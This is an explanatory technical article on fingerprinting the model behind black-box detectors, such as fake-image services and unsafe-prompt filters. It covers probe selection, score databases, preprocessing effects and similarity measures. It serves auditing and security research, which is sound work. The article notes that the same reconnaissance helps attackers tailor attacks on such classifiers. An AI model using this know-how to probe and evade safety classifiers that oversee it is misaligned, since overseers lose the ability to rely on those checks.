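# Identifying the model behind a black-box detector from its scores

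## What it means to identify the model behind a detector

A detector is a machine-learning classifier that gives an input a score for belonging to a target class, such as fake images, machine-written text, malware or unsafe prompts to a chatbot. Companies sell many detectors as black boxes, which means customers can send inputs and read the scores but cannot see the network's architecture, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its training data. Identifying the model means working out which model the detector uses from its scores alone. The basic method is to send the detector a fixed set of inputs, collect its scores, and look for a known model that gives nearly the same scores to the same inputs.

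Researchers usually call this kind of work model fingerprinting. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey about large language models, defines it as attribution by similarity, where the evidence can be a model's parameters, its internal representations or its behaviour. Someone testing a black-box detector can observe only its behaviour. There seems to be no published study of the whole procedure on detectors in commercial use. Most of the measured evidence comes from image classifiers and language models, and applying it to detectors requires some care.

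### A service that sells a "probability fake"

A black-box detector might be a paid service that accepts an image and returns one number between 0 and 1, the probability that the image is fake. Real services are similar. The sample reply in Sightengine's documentation, *AI-Generated Image Detection*, contains a single result, 0.01. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine commercial tools on political images. All nine returned a probability, and six also returned a yes-or-no verdict.

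The number is the score, and the verdict, or label, comes from comparing the score with a threshold. Hive's *Image and Video Detection*, the documentation of another commercial service, recommends a threshold of 0.9 for images. In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) applied a threshold of 0.5 to every detector they tested. At that setting, Hive's service caught 24 of 79 fakes and raised no false alarms on 21 real photographs. It could not have caught more fakes at 0.9. Because customers can change the threshold, which can change the labels but not the scores, the scores are better evidence about the underlying network.

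Detectors report scores in different forms. Of the five commercial services that Deshmukh and colleagues tested, one reports a number from 0 to 100, and another runs several sub-checks and returns a label and a confidence level for each. They had to convert each service's output to a single probability of "fake" before comparing them, and an outsider trying to identify a model has to do the same.

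Developers often build the model that produces the score from a backbone, a network already trained on a large general task (pretraining). They add a small output stage and train the result on real and fake examples, either freezing the backbone's weights or letting some of them change (fine-tuning). *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as a "student" that copies its early layers from a public "teacher".

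For *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) built 60 detectors by combining six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of deepfake training data. The pretraining was either on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or on face recognition. Three of the backbones are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small local filters over the image. The other three are Transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to each other.

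### The procedure in five steps

1. Gather known models. These are the candidates, and they can include variants: known models that someone has changed by fine-tuning, pruning (removing weights), quantization (storing weights at lower precision) or processing the input first.
2. Choose the inputs. The probe set is a fixed list of inputs, $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, that every candidate and the unknown detector will all receive.
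3. Record the scores. Each detector $D$ yields a score vector $s(D) = (D(x_1), \ldots, D(x_n))$, always in the same order. The stored vectors of the candidates form the reference database.
4. Compare the unknown detector's vector with each stored one, using some measure of likeness such as cosine similarity, and find the closest candidate.
5. Accept or reject that candidate. If the likeness passes a preset level, the answer is the candidate's name. If it does not, the answer is "none of these".

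In a made-up example, an unknown service scores four images, of which the first and third are fake, at 0.97, 0.12, 0.58 and 0.40. Candidate A gives 0.96, 0.14, 0.61 and 0.37, and candidate B gives 0.99, 0.03, 0.91 and 0.08. At a threshold of 0.5, all three detectors label every image correctly, so only the scores can separate A from B. The service and A both score the last two images fairly close to 0.5, while B scores them close to 1 and 0, so A is the better match. In practice, four images would prove very little.

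*Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) divides classifier fingerprinting into three parts that closely match this outline: choosing the queries (step 2), representing the answers (step 3) and deciding from the comparison (steps 4 and 5). The decision step also requires a pool of fingerprints from unrelated models, because judging whether two fingerprints are close enough to match requires knowing how close those of unrelated models can be.

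The last step is easy to skip, but skipping it is a mistake because some candidate is always the closest, even when the hidden model is not among them. In closed-set identification, the hidden model is certainly in the database, so the closest candidate is a reasonable answer. In open-set identification, the model may be missing. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026), which studies the hidden retrievers that fetch documents for search systems, defines the open-set goal as naming the model if it is among the candidates and otherwise stating explicitly that it is not.

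An experiment by Chen and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. For each candidate backbone, they made pairs of images that the backbone processes almost identically, sent both images of each pair to the black box, and counted how often the two labels agreed. This method named the right backbone for all 126 classifiers whose backbone was among the candidates. For 18 classifiers built on a backbone that they had left out, it correctly returned "no match" for only 13 and named a wrong backbone for the other five.

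### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

The simplest task is to confirm or reject one suspected model. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) describes the typical case, in which an owner suspects that a service runs a pirated, slightly modified copy of their network and has to distinguish such a copy from an independently trained model. *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) calls this task "detection", which can be confusing when the model under test is itself a detector.

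Identification starts without a suspected model and ends with either a name or no decision. Testing 1,000 candidates one after another would take about 500 queries on average, even if a single query were enough to dismiss each wrong one. Maho and colleagues instead chose each image to rule out as many of the remaining candidates as possible. On a set of more than 1,000 image classifiers, all already in the database, a successful test took at most three queries and identification at most five. These counts depend on the model being in the database and on its answers exactly matching the stored ones. A modified model that is missing from the database requires a statistical comparison over more inputs.

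Extraction aims to produce a working copy of a model. According to MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the attacker queries the victim model repeatedly and uses the answers as labels to train a separate model that mimics it. Hiding the scores does not prevent this. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) reports that Tramèr and colleagues reconstructed or approximated models in 2016 even when the service returned only the predicted class. Extraction can succeed without revealing which model was copied, whereas identification reveals the model's name but provides a copy only if the model is public.

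*Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) describes content attribution as finding which generator produced a given image. This is a different task from identifying the detector, but the two are easy to confuse because commercial detectors often do attribution as well. Hive returns a second set of scores over dozens of generators, and Sightengine advertises its per-generator scores as "a complete fingerprint of the content". A high score for Midjourney is information about where the image came from and does not identify the network that computed the scores, although the extra scores could help with that by making the score vector richer.

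For language models, the distinction between analysing a text and querying a model is less clear, because the text is the hidden model's own output. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) therefore uses "black-box model identification" for both. That usage does not suit detectors, because the image and the score come from different systems.

### How exact an answer can be

"Which model is it?" can have a precise answer or a vague one, and a claim of success means little until one knows which.

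| Level | Example of an answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | This public detector, unchanged | The threshold and other settings of the service |
| Model family | This public detector or a variant of it | Which changes the operator made |
| Backbone | A detector built on EfficientNet-B4 | The detector's training data, and often its pretraining |
| Architecture type | A CNN | Nearly everything else |

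Identifying a model only to the level of the lower rows still leaves several candidates. Among the 60 detectors that Mamede and colleagues built, knowing that the hidden model is a CNN leaves 30 possibilities, and knowing its exact backbone leaves ten.

Identifying the exact model takes more evidence than identifying its family. In their closed-set experiments, Maho and colleagues could always trace a modified classifier to its original, and so to its family, but occasionally failed to identify the modification. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identified 94 language models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". Parikh uses "family" more loosely, for 27 groups of models. Ten answers identified the exact model 54.5% of the time and its family 63.6% of the time. With forty answers, the figures were 92.5% and 96.0%.

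The backbone row covers identifying either an architecture or a particular set of pretrained weights. Chen and colleagues told apart classifiers built on two copies of AlexNet, an early CNN, from different software collections, so their method identified a particular set of weights.

Some of these answers are already public. Hive's *ai-generated-image-detection*, a model card for version 1.0 of its detector, lists the model as a CNN with the EfficientNet-B4 architecture, but lists the training data collection method as "Unknown". The card dates from March 2025 and may not describe what the company runs today. Sightengine continually updates its model, so any match describes the model only as of the test date.

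A detector may also use more than one model, so no single name would be right. Hive's *deepfake-image-detection* lists two networks, EfficientNet-B4 and YoloV8, for a detector that first finds faces and then classifies them. Google's *Detect AI-generated images* covers a service that combines the findings of several models, but describes them only by the kinds of traces they analyse.

### Who wants the answer, and what they can see

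An attacker wants to know the model because the knowledge can "help tailor the attack", according to MITRE's *Discover AI Model Family*. Maho and colleagues mention both this motive and that of a competitor, who may be curious about what a rival runs in production. Both usually see only what any paying customer sees, which Chen and colleagues divide into three possibilities: the raw scores, scores that the operator has deliberately perturbed, or the top label alone. Sometimes they can see more, because MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs* warns that a system's replies or logs may contain class scores it does not need to expose.

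An auditor also sees the service only from outside, but wants to know whether it runs the model its provider claims. Parikh checked 96 endpoints that offered open language models by name, at a total cost of $7.20, and 92 answered like the model they were labeled as. One labeled as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick turned out to be serving Google's Gemma 4. A buyer may likewise want to know whether a vendor's "own" model derives from somebody else's. Auditors choose their inputs, but they don't control what the provider does to those inputs before the model receives them. In Parikh's tests, a one-line instruction like one a provider might add lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points.

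The owner of a model has an advantage over all of these people. In the setting Godinot and colleagues describe, the owner can only query the suspect model, but has full access to the original network and its training data and can use both to pick revealing inputs. Owners of public backbones have a related worry about misuse, and Chen and colleagues give the example of a developer who does not want others to build weapon classifiers on a published model.

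The operator of the detector already knows which model is behind it, but wants to find out whether an outsider could identify that model. The operator can check by running the five steps against its own service, with access to the true weights and the complete logs.

### Many classes and one number

Godinot and colleagues note that most of this literature studies image classification, usually with many classes. Maho and colleagues worked with classifiers that sort pictures into 1,000 classes. They saw only the top one, three or five class names, without scores. An ordered list of five names out of 1,000 is so informative that they could identify 90% of the families with a single image. With the top name alone, one image was rarely enough.

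A detector has two classes and usually returns one number. If it returns only the label, each answer carries at most one bit, and separating 1,000 candidates takes at least ten answers even if each splits the remaining candidates in half. Real answers will split them far less evenly, because good detectors agree on most images. Chen and colleagues saw this when they probed classifiers built on a backbone called VGG16 with image pairs made for its close relative VGG19, a wrong candidate. On a task with 100 classes, the labels within a pair agreed 4% to 13% of the time. On a two-class task, telling dogs from cats, they agreed 66% to 86% of the time, so the wrong candidate looked nearly right.

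A score carries more information than a label. Even a score with two decimal places can take 101 values, though a detector that gives mostly extreme scores will use few of them. Nobody appears to have measured how far this extra information makes up for the missing classes on commercial detectors. Deshmukh and colleagues came close to having the data when they ran five commercial and 24 open-source detectors on the same 100 images, which amounts to the first three steps of the procedure. But they wanted to rank the detectors against the true labels, which does not require comparing one detector's scores with another's.

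## Building the reference database and choosing the test inputs

A stored score vector is useful only if the hidden detector would return nearly the same scores when running the same model. The scores also depend on details that developers often don't record, such as how the software shrinks an image before passing it to the network. The choice of images matters just as much, because good detectors give nearly the same answer as each other on most images.

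### What a database entry has to record

An entry should describe a candidate well enough for somebody else to run it again and get the same numbers.

| Field | Made-up example |
|---|---|
| Version and weights | Release 1.2, with a checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes) |
| Input processing | Decode with Pillow 11.3, shrink to 256 × 256 pixels, keep the central 224 × 224 |
| Score definition | Probability of "fake", averaged over ten crops |
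| Score vector | 500 scores in a fixed order, with a checksum for each image file |
| Date | The day of the run |

The weights need their own record because several models can share an architecture. Maho and colleagues experimented on a collection that contained six versions of EfficientNet-B0, each trained separately. They counted these as different models, and their method could tell them apart.

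The same weights and image can produce different scores depending on how the score is defined, which is easy to overlook. *Look Closer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that cuts an image into as many as 64 small patches, computes a probability of "fake" for each and averages the probabilities. Averaging the network's raw outputs before converting them to a probability would give a different score. If two patches have log-odds of 4 and −2 for "fake", their probabilities are 0.98 and 0.12, which average to 0.55, but their average log-odds of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73.

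Even the direction of a score can depend on a setting. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) examined a score that measures how much adding a little noise to an image changes a pretrained network's description of it. The score relies on the descriptions of real photographs changing less than those of fakes. This held for all seven image generators tested when the noise was very weak, but it reversed for two of them when the noise was five times as strong, so their fakes looked more "real" than the photographs. An entry for such a detector has to include the noise level. It should also include repeated runs, because scores from two runs with fresh noise correlated at 0.989, not exactly 1.

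The date matters because services change. *AdaptPrint* (2026), a paper on identifying the language models behind online services, assumes that the hidden model doesn't change during a short series of queries, because updates usually take longer to deploy. That seems reasonable for an afternoon of testing, but much less so for scores collected over several months.

### How a resize or a crop can make the right model look wrong

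A common way to prepare photographs for a classifier is to shrink them to 256 × 256 pixels and keep the central 224 × 224. *RobustART* (2021) describes this procedure, with the Pillow library's "bilinear" method as the default for shrinking. The crop discards about 23% of the shrunken image. If an operator runs the same weights but shrinks the whole image straight to 224 × 224, the input includes the edges that the crop would have removed and shows everything else slightly smaller. The scores will therefore differ from the stored ones.

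Zhang and colleagues warn that resizing may alter the fine-scale evidence on which detection relies. In the made-up example of the previous section, the scores of candidates A and B never differed by more than 0.30. If a different resize moved A's score for the last image from 0.37 to 0.70, that change of 0.33 would be larger than any difference between A and B, and it would change the label from "real" to "fake" at a threshold of 0.5.

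Zhou and Wang measured the size of this effect across a whole test set by running one detector on the same images twice, once shrinking each image before cropping it and once cropping it at its original resolution. They reported AUC, the chance that a random fake gets a more fake-looking score than a random real image, where 0.5 is guessing. Without shrinking, AUC fell from 0.911 to 0.528 for fakes from the generator BigGAN and rose from 0.834 to 0.989 for fakes from Midjourney. AUC can change this much only if many images change places in the ranking. Someone comparing the two sets of scores could easily conclude that they came from two detectors with opposite strengths.

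The best crop depends on the candidate detector. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) reports that cropping highly textured regions instead of the centre improved the detectors DMID and RINE but made NPR worse, because NPR expects a particular crop format.

The choice of software also matters. *SysNoise* (2023) tests four image decoders and 11 resizing methods, which makes 44 combinations before any cropping. Methods with the same name can also differ between libraries. According to *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021), the differences are hard to see in ordinary photographs but can cause wrong predictions. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) gives one reason for the differences between libraries. When shrinking an image, the Pillow library averages over a wider area of the original, while scikit-image first blurs the image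 by an amount that depends on the scale. According to the paper, its results do not establish that classifiers are exceptionally fragile. Changing the library probably won't matter for most scores, but it will for some borderline ones.

Resizing or re-saving an image can change a detector's score, so an outsider should send the service exactly the same files that the candidates received, not screenshots or re-saved copies. *Déjà VAE* (2026) tested several detectors on a version of Chameleon, a collection of difficult real and generated images, in which the fakes had been given the same sizes as the real images. Every detector did worse on this version, and most of the drop came from one extra resize and one extra save as a JPEG.

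The necessary records may not exist. Zhang and colleagues could not fully establish how they had processed the images in all of their own earlier runs. Their manuscript described cropping at the original resolution, but the code they had kept first resized each image to 299 × 299.

It makes sense to store several entries for each candidate, one for each plausible way of preparing the images. This takes more computing but no more queries to the service. *The TellTail of Embeddings* makes the same point about search systems, where the number of queries sent to the target does not grow with the number of candidates if all candidates share one set of queries. However, more entries make it more likely that a wrong one will match by accident.

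### Inputs that are too easy or too hard

If every candidate labels an image correctly, its label can't help identify the one in the black box. Maho and colleagues tested whether a black box was a variant of a suspected model, using a threshold that wrongly accepted 5% of unrelated models. When the suspected model classified all 100 test images correctly, the test recognised only 0.6% of its variants. When the model classified 30 correctly and 70 incorrectly, the test recognised 91.7%.

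Using only images that the model got wrong also failed, with 0.1% recognised. This is more surprising, and it happened partly because answers were recorded only as "right" or "wrong". The comparison then measured how well one model's pattern of rights and wrongs predicted the other's. A model that is wrong every time has no pattern to compare, just like one that is right every time.

A direct comparison of the answers avoids this problem. Godinot and colleagues propose a very simple test that uses only the suspected model's mistakes and checks whether the black box gives the same wrong answers. Let $\alpha$ be the accuracy of the suspected model, $\alpha'$ the accuracy of the model in the black box, and $\delta$ the share of all inputs on which they disagree. Among the suspected model's mistakes, the share on which they disagree, $\delta_C$, is then at least

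$$\delta_C \ge \frac{\delta - (1-\alpha')}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose two detectors are each 95% accurate and disagree on 8% of images. A random image then has an 8% chance of revealing the difference. For an image that the suspected detector gets wrong, the formula gives a chance of at least 60%. With only two labels, the chance is exactly 80%, because the detectors must both be wrong on 1% of all images and each must be wrong alone on another 4%. In that two-label case, three random images would all miss the difference about 78% of the time, compared with 0.8% for three images that the suspected detector gets wrong.

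If a classifier is 95% accurate, finding 100 images it misclassifies takes about 2,000 images with known true labels. More accurate classifiers require more images, and Maho and colleagues name almost perfect classifiers as a limit of their method.

This limit matters because detectors can be nearly perfect on an easy test set. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that examined whole images and found it 99.01% accurate on a set of real and generated faces, so it would misclassify about one in 100 random images from that set. On Chameleon, one of their patch-based detectors reached only 68% to 71%, depending on which saved weights they used. Chameleon is therefore a much better source of test images.

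Inputs can also be too hard. When a model is very uncertain about an image, a small change to the model's weights or to the image may change the label, so the model and its variants stop giving the same answers. For example, re-saving an image might move its score only from 0.497 to 0.503, but that changes the label if the threshold is 0.5. Such an image may still be useful to an outsider who can see the scores, but the label alone is close to random.

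### Ordinary, contested, altered and random inputs

The simplest set of test inputs is a random sample of ordinary images. A better set consists of the images on which the candidate models disagree most. *Fingerprinting Classifiers With Benign Inputs* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2023), the journal version of the *FBI* paper, finds these by running every known model on every image and measuring the entropy of the labels. Entropy is highest when the labels are spread most evenly, which for a detector with two labels means that half of the candidates label the image "fake".

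They compared these choices with IP-Guard, an earlier method that alters images until they lie close to a decision boundary, where the suspected model switches from one label to another. The table shows the share of variants each approach recognised, again with 5% of unrelated models mistaken for variants.

| Test images | 100 images | 200 images |
|---|---|---|
| Altered to lie near a boundary (IP-Guard) | 66.9% | 72.7% |
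| Random ordinary images | 79.4% | 91.5% |
| 30% right, 70% wrong for the suspected model | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Most contested images | 95.2% | 97.6% |

Choosing the images carefully helps most when queries are scarce. At 200 images, the contested set was only about six points better than a random sample.

Tests with the boundary images identified every variant that stored its weights at half the usual precision, but only 0.5% of those whose layers had all been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning moves the boundaries, so an image placed right next to one may end up far from it.

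However, Godinot and colleagues got a different ranking on other sets of models. With 100 queries, IP-Guard recognised 94% of pruned copies, compared with 71% for random ordinary images. It also recognised every copy adapted to another dataset, compared with 48%. So boundary images can work better than ordinary ones, depending on the models and the changes to them. But the simple test based on the suspected model's mistakes did about as well in both cases (91% and 100%), and it does not require altering any images.

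Boundary images also have practical drawbacks for identification. Each candidate needs its own set, so 30 candidates with 100 images each would require 3,000 queries, compared with 100 for a shared set of 100 images. An operator may screen out inputs that lie suspiciously close to a boundary.

Using random noise as the test input requires no collection of images. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes (2023) used it in *Black Boxes, White Noise* to find classifiers that do the same job when nobody has suitable test data. They gathered 56,355 classifiers from the code-sharing site GitHub and fed pairs of them inputs made of random numbers between −1 and 1. To check the method, they trained their own models for tasks such as reading handwritten digits and made 1,037 comparisons with models from the collection. They judged whether two models did the same job by comparing how the models ranked the random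 inputs, and were right in 94% of cases.

That is impressive for inputs that look like television static, but identifying a specific model requires telling it apart from others that do the same job. Two digit readers trained separately with the same design were one of the most similar pairs in the study, which is useful only for finding models that do the same job. Differences in design caused the ranking method to miss matches. When the reference was a convolutional network and nearly all the other models were not, it missed all 38 of the matches on which it gave a verdict.

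Noise has other drawbacks for testing a detector. One digit classifier labelled noise "5" far more often than any other digit, and a detector might label almost all of it "fake". The published results also used 20,000 random inputs per comparison, although more than 3,000 seemed to be enough. Someone who holds both models can easily run that many, but they would be expensive for a customer who pays for each query.

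For image detectors, a more promising source of contested inputs is a mixture of fakes from many generators. In Zhou and Wang's tests, a score based on added noise had an AUC of 0.931 on BigGAN images and 0.587 on Midjourney images. A score based on how well another network could reconstruct each image, without shrinking it first, had an AUC of 0.605 on BigGAN and 0.954 on Midjourney. A probe set with fakes from both generators would separate these two detectors easily, while a set from one generator could reveal only half of the difference between them.

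### Choosing the next input greedily

All of these probe sets can be fixed in advance. An outsider can save queries by choosing each input in light of the previous answers. Suppose there are four candidates, A to D, one of which is certainly in the black box, and the outsider has already recorded their answers to three images:

| Candidate | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wolf | wolf | cat |
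| B | wolf | dog | cat |
| C | wolf | fox | cat |
| D | wolf | fox | lynx |

The greedy method of Maho and colleagues picks the image that is expected to leave the fewest candidates. If each of $N$ candidates is equally likely, and $n_y$ of them give the answer $y$ to image $x$, then that answer has probability $n_y/N$ and leaves $n_y$ candidates. The expected number left is

$$s(x) = \sum_y \frac{n_y^2}{N}.$$

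1. Image 1 scores $4^2/4 = 4$, because everyone answers "wolf" and nobody is ruled out. Image 2 scores $(1+1+4)/4 = 1.5$, and image 3 scores $(9+1)/4 = 2.5$. The outsider sends image 2.
2. If the answer is "wolf", the model is A. If it is "dog", the model is B.
3. If the answer is "fox", C and D remain. Image 3 separates them, so the outsider sends it next.

This takes one query for A or B and two for C or D, an average of 1.5. The method is called greedy because it takes the best next step without planning the whole sequence, so it can use more queries than necessary. It needs only the candidates' answers, not the true labels of the images.

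Maho and colleagues used 35 original classifiers trained on ImageNet and 1,046 variants of them. They discarded any variant that had lost more than 15% of the original's accuracy. They recorded every model's answers to 20,000 images in advance, about 21.6 million answers in total. The hidden model was always one of the 1,081 in the database.

Identification took at most five queries, and one was usually enough to find the family if the black box returned its top five classes. One was rarely enough with only the top class. For one image to separate all 35 originals, they would have to give 35 different answers, at least 34 of them wrong, which almost never happens with accurate models. The lower-ranked classes reveal more because training pushes only the top answer towards the correct class, so the rest depend largely on the individual model.

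The number of queries grew slowly with the size of the database. Identifying the exact model from its top class took about 0.002 more queries on average for each additional candidate, or about two per 1,000. The few failures involved variants of the same original that gave identical answers to all 20,000 images, so no selection method could have separated them.

### From 1,000 classes to one bit

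These results do not carry over directly to a detector, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while an ordered list of five classes out of 1,000 has almost $10^{15}$ possible values. Separating 1,000 candidates takes at least ten yes-or-no answers ($2^{10} = 1024$), even with ideal images.

An image provides a full bit only if half of the remaining candidates label it fake, and real images fall far short of that. If 95% of the candidates give the same label, as they might on a fairly easy image, the answer provides only 0.29 bits on average. At that rate, identifying one of 1,000 candidates would take at least 35 queries on average. In the example with four candidates, a detector's two labels could at best split them two and two, so identification would always take two queries instead of 1.5 on average.

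Two scores reported to two decimal places have 10,201 possible combinations, enough in principle to tell 1,000 candidates apart. But the greedy method rules out every candidate whose answer differs from the black box's, and scores rarely match exactly when the software differs. An outsider could rule out only candidates whose scores differ by more than some tolerance, say 0.05. Even then, if resizing moved one score by more than the tolerance, the method would permanently rule out the right model.

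For a deployed detector, sending a fixed probe set and comparing whole score vectors takes more queries but is probably safer, because one bad score cannot decide the result. The greedy method can still help choose that set beforehand, using only the candidates.

### How many inputs are enough

Godinot and colleagues provide the best comparison of query budgets. They divide fingerprinting into queries, representation and detection, so that one part can be changed at a time. Queries can come from four sources: random samples, inputs altered to change a model's answer, inputs the model gets wrong, and groups of similar inputs made from one original. The representation can be the raw answers, comparisons within chosen pairs of answers, or a table comparing every answer with every other. The detection step either measures the distance between two fingerprints or trains a classifier to compare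 them. Comparing detectors' score vectors by cosine similarity, for example, uses raw answers as the representation and a distance for detection.

Mixing parts from existing methods produced about 100 new ones. Many were worse than the originals, but some simple changes helped. For example, IP-Guard recognised about 10 percentage points more copies when it started from images that the model got wrong.

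Most methods improved quickly up to about 50 queries on one collection of models and 100 on another, then levelled off. The levelling-off point depended on the collection and hardly at all on the method. Some methods got worse between 100 and 400 queries, all of them ones that compared a model's answers with each other. Godinot and colleagues suspect that with more queries these comparisons start to look alike for all models, related or not.

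A budget of 50 to 100 is therefore only a reasonable starting point for a detector. The classifiers in these tests had between 10 and 120 classes, and the task was to confirm one suspected model. The collections were also fairly easy, since the simple test based on mistakes did as well as most of the elaborate methods. An outsider who sees only yes-or-no labels and has many candidates should expect to need more.

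Which queries to send may matter more than how many. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, give a mathematical account of good and bad query sets. They start from the distance between two models' answers to a query $q$ and write its square as a sum:

$$d_q^2(f, f') = \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} \alpha_\ell(q)\,\phi_\ell(f, f').$$

Each term represents one way models can differ. The factor $\phi_\ell(f,f')$ measures how much $f$ and $f'$ differ in that way, and the weight $\alpha_\ell(q)$ measures how strongly the query $q$ reveals that difference. A query carries signal if at least one of its weights is nonzero. Otherwise it is "orthogonal" and cannot distinguish any models.

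Let $\rho$ be the largest chance, across all $r$ kinds of difference, that a random query has zero weight for a given kind. The probability that $m$ queries are not enough to do better than guessing is at most $r\rho^m$, plus a term that shrinks as the number of known models grows. The first term falls exponentially with $m$. With one kind of difference and $\rho = 0.7$, 11 queries bring it below 2.5%. With $\rho = 0.95$, it takes 72. But doing better than guessing is a low standard, and in the simulations extra queries could not make up for having too few known models.

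They tested the theory on language models with three tasks: detecting whether a model had been fine-tuned on questions about politics, whether a hidden instruction biased its advice, and whether the model had access to restricted documents. To find good queries without knowing the subject, they built a table of squared distances, with a row for each query and a column for each pair of known models. They then used a standard matrix decomposition to estimate each query's weight. In all three tasks, the queries they estimated to carry signal did at least as well as a mixture, and the mixture did at least as well as those they estimated to be orthogonal. In the document task, about ten good queries brought the error close to zero, while about 20 bad ones left it above 10%. Their estimates agreed only modestly with the labels they had assigned to the queries in advance. Even the worst queries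 usually beat guessing.

These tasks sort models into two groups, which is easier than naming one model among many. Still, the table is easy to build for detectors, because comparing two scores only takes subtraction. For candidates A and B in the earlier made-up example, the squared differences on the four images are about 0.001, 0.012, 0.090 and 0.084. An outsider with only two queries should send the last two images, since they account for 93% of the total.

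They are also the images on which A is least certain, so their scores might change most if the service resized them differently. Before relying on them, the outsider can run each candidate on several slightly different versions of every image. An image belongs in the probe set if its scores vary much more between candidates than between versions for any one candidate.

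## Measuring the similarity of two score vectors

With one score vector from the service and one from each candidate, the next step is to measure how alike two vectors are. A common choice is cosine similarity. For two score vectors $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Scores between 0 and 1 are never negative, so neither is the cosine similarity of two score vectors.

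In the made-up example below, U is the unknown service and A and B are candidates.

| Image | U | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Fake 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Fake 3 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Real 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Real 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Real 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The cosine with U is 0.998 for A and 0.753 for B. This ranks them correctly, but 0.753 looks fairly high given that B and U disagree about four of the six images at a threshold of 0.5. A broken detector that returned 0.50 for every image would have a higher cosine with U than B does, at 0.817.

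### Why unrelated detectors look alike

Any two competent detectors give high scores to most fakes and low scores to most real images. Their score vectors therefore point in roughly the same direction even if the detectors have nothing else in common.

A little algebra shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that half of the images are fake and that two detectors both give fakes an average score of $m_1$ and real images an average of $m_0$. Within each class, their scores vary around these averages with variance $v$, and one detector's variation is unrelated to the other's. On a large probe set, their cosine similarity is then

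$$\frac{m_1^2+m_0^2}{m_1^2+m_0^2+2v}.$$

Suppose two detectors each give scores that average 0.9 on positive examples and 0.1 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class. If the classes are the same size and the detectors' scores vary independently within each class, the cosine similarity between their score vectors is about 0.976. A cosine that high between two good detectors may therefore mean only that both are good.

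Labels have the same problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions, because both are right that often. For two models with 50% accuracy, the minimum is 25%. They also found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after correcting for accuracy. If the same is true of detectors, they will become harder to tell apart as they improve.

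### Subtracting the class averages

A simple correction is to remove the part of each score that the true label explains. For each detector, the outsider averages its scores over the fakes and subtracts that average from the score of every fake, then does the same for the real images. If $c(i)$ is the true class of image $i$, the class-centred score is

$$\tilde a_i = a_i-\bar a_{c(i)}.$$

U's averages are 0.75 for fakes and 0.25 for real images, so its class-centred scores are (0.20, 0.15, −0.35, 0.35, −0.15, −0.20). B has the same two averages, but its class-centred scores are (−0.35, 0.20, 0.15, −0.20, 0.35, −0.15). The cosine between U and B is now −0.50, while that between U and A is still 0.998. In the algebraic example, class-centring lowers the similarity of the two unrelated detectors from 0.976 to 0.

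Subtracting each detector's overall average does not remove the gap between its scores for fake and real images. The resulting similarity, the Pearson correlation, is therefore still 0.94 for the unrelated detectors in the algebraic example.

Six images illustrate the arithmetic but are too few to support a conclusion. Subtracting two averages leaves only four of the six scores free to vary, so cosines between unrelated detectors would typically range as far as ±0.5. With 100 images, the typical spread is about ±0.1.

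Class-centring requires true labels, which an outsider who collected the images usually has. For unlabelled images, Maho and colleagues suggest using a majority vote among the known models as the label. Class-centring also requires scores that vary within each class. If a detector gives every fake 1.00 and every real image 0.00, its class-centred scores are all zero and the cosine is undefined. If the scores are close to 1 and 0, tiny differences determine the cosine. Converting the scores to log-odds first can help, since 0.990 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9, but only if the service reports enough decimal places.

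Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, show how well centring can work in a more favourable setting. They wanted to detect when someone had trained a copy of an encoder on its outputs. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a long list of numbers. They subtracted the average from each position in the list before computing cosines. Copies had average similarities of 0.39 to 0.95 with the original, while independently trained encoders stayed below 0.01.

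Detectors are unlikely to separate as cleanly as encoders. Each encoder arranges its hundreds of numbers in its own way, so there is no reason to expect unrelated encoders to line up. But all detectors' scores measure the same thing, and some images are hard for nearly all detectors. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI-image detectors, reports that different kinds of detector can catch images that others miss, but that some images may evade all the kinds it tested. Such images give even unrelated detectors a positive similarity after class-centring.

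Dziedzic and colleagues found a weakness in cosine similarity that matters less for detectors. Shuffling the numbers in a copied encoder's output reduced its cosine similarity to about 0.003. A detector's operator cannot shuffle the score vector this way, because each entry is the score for an image that the outsider chose.

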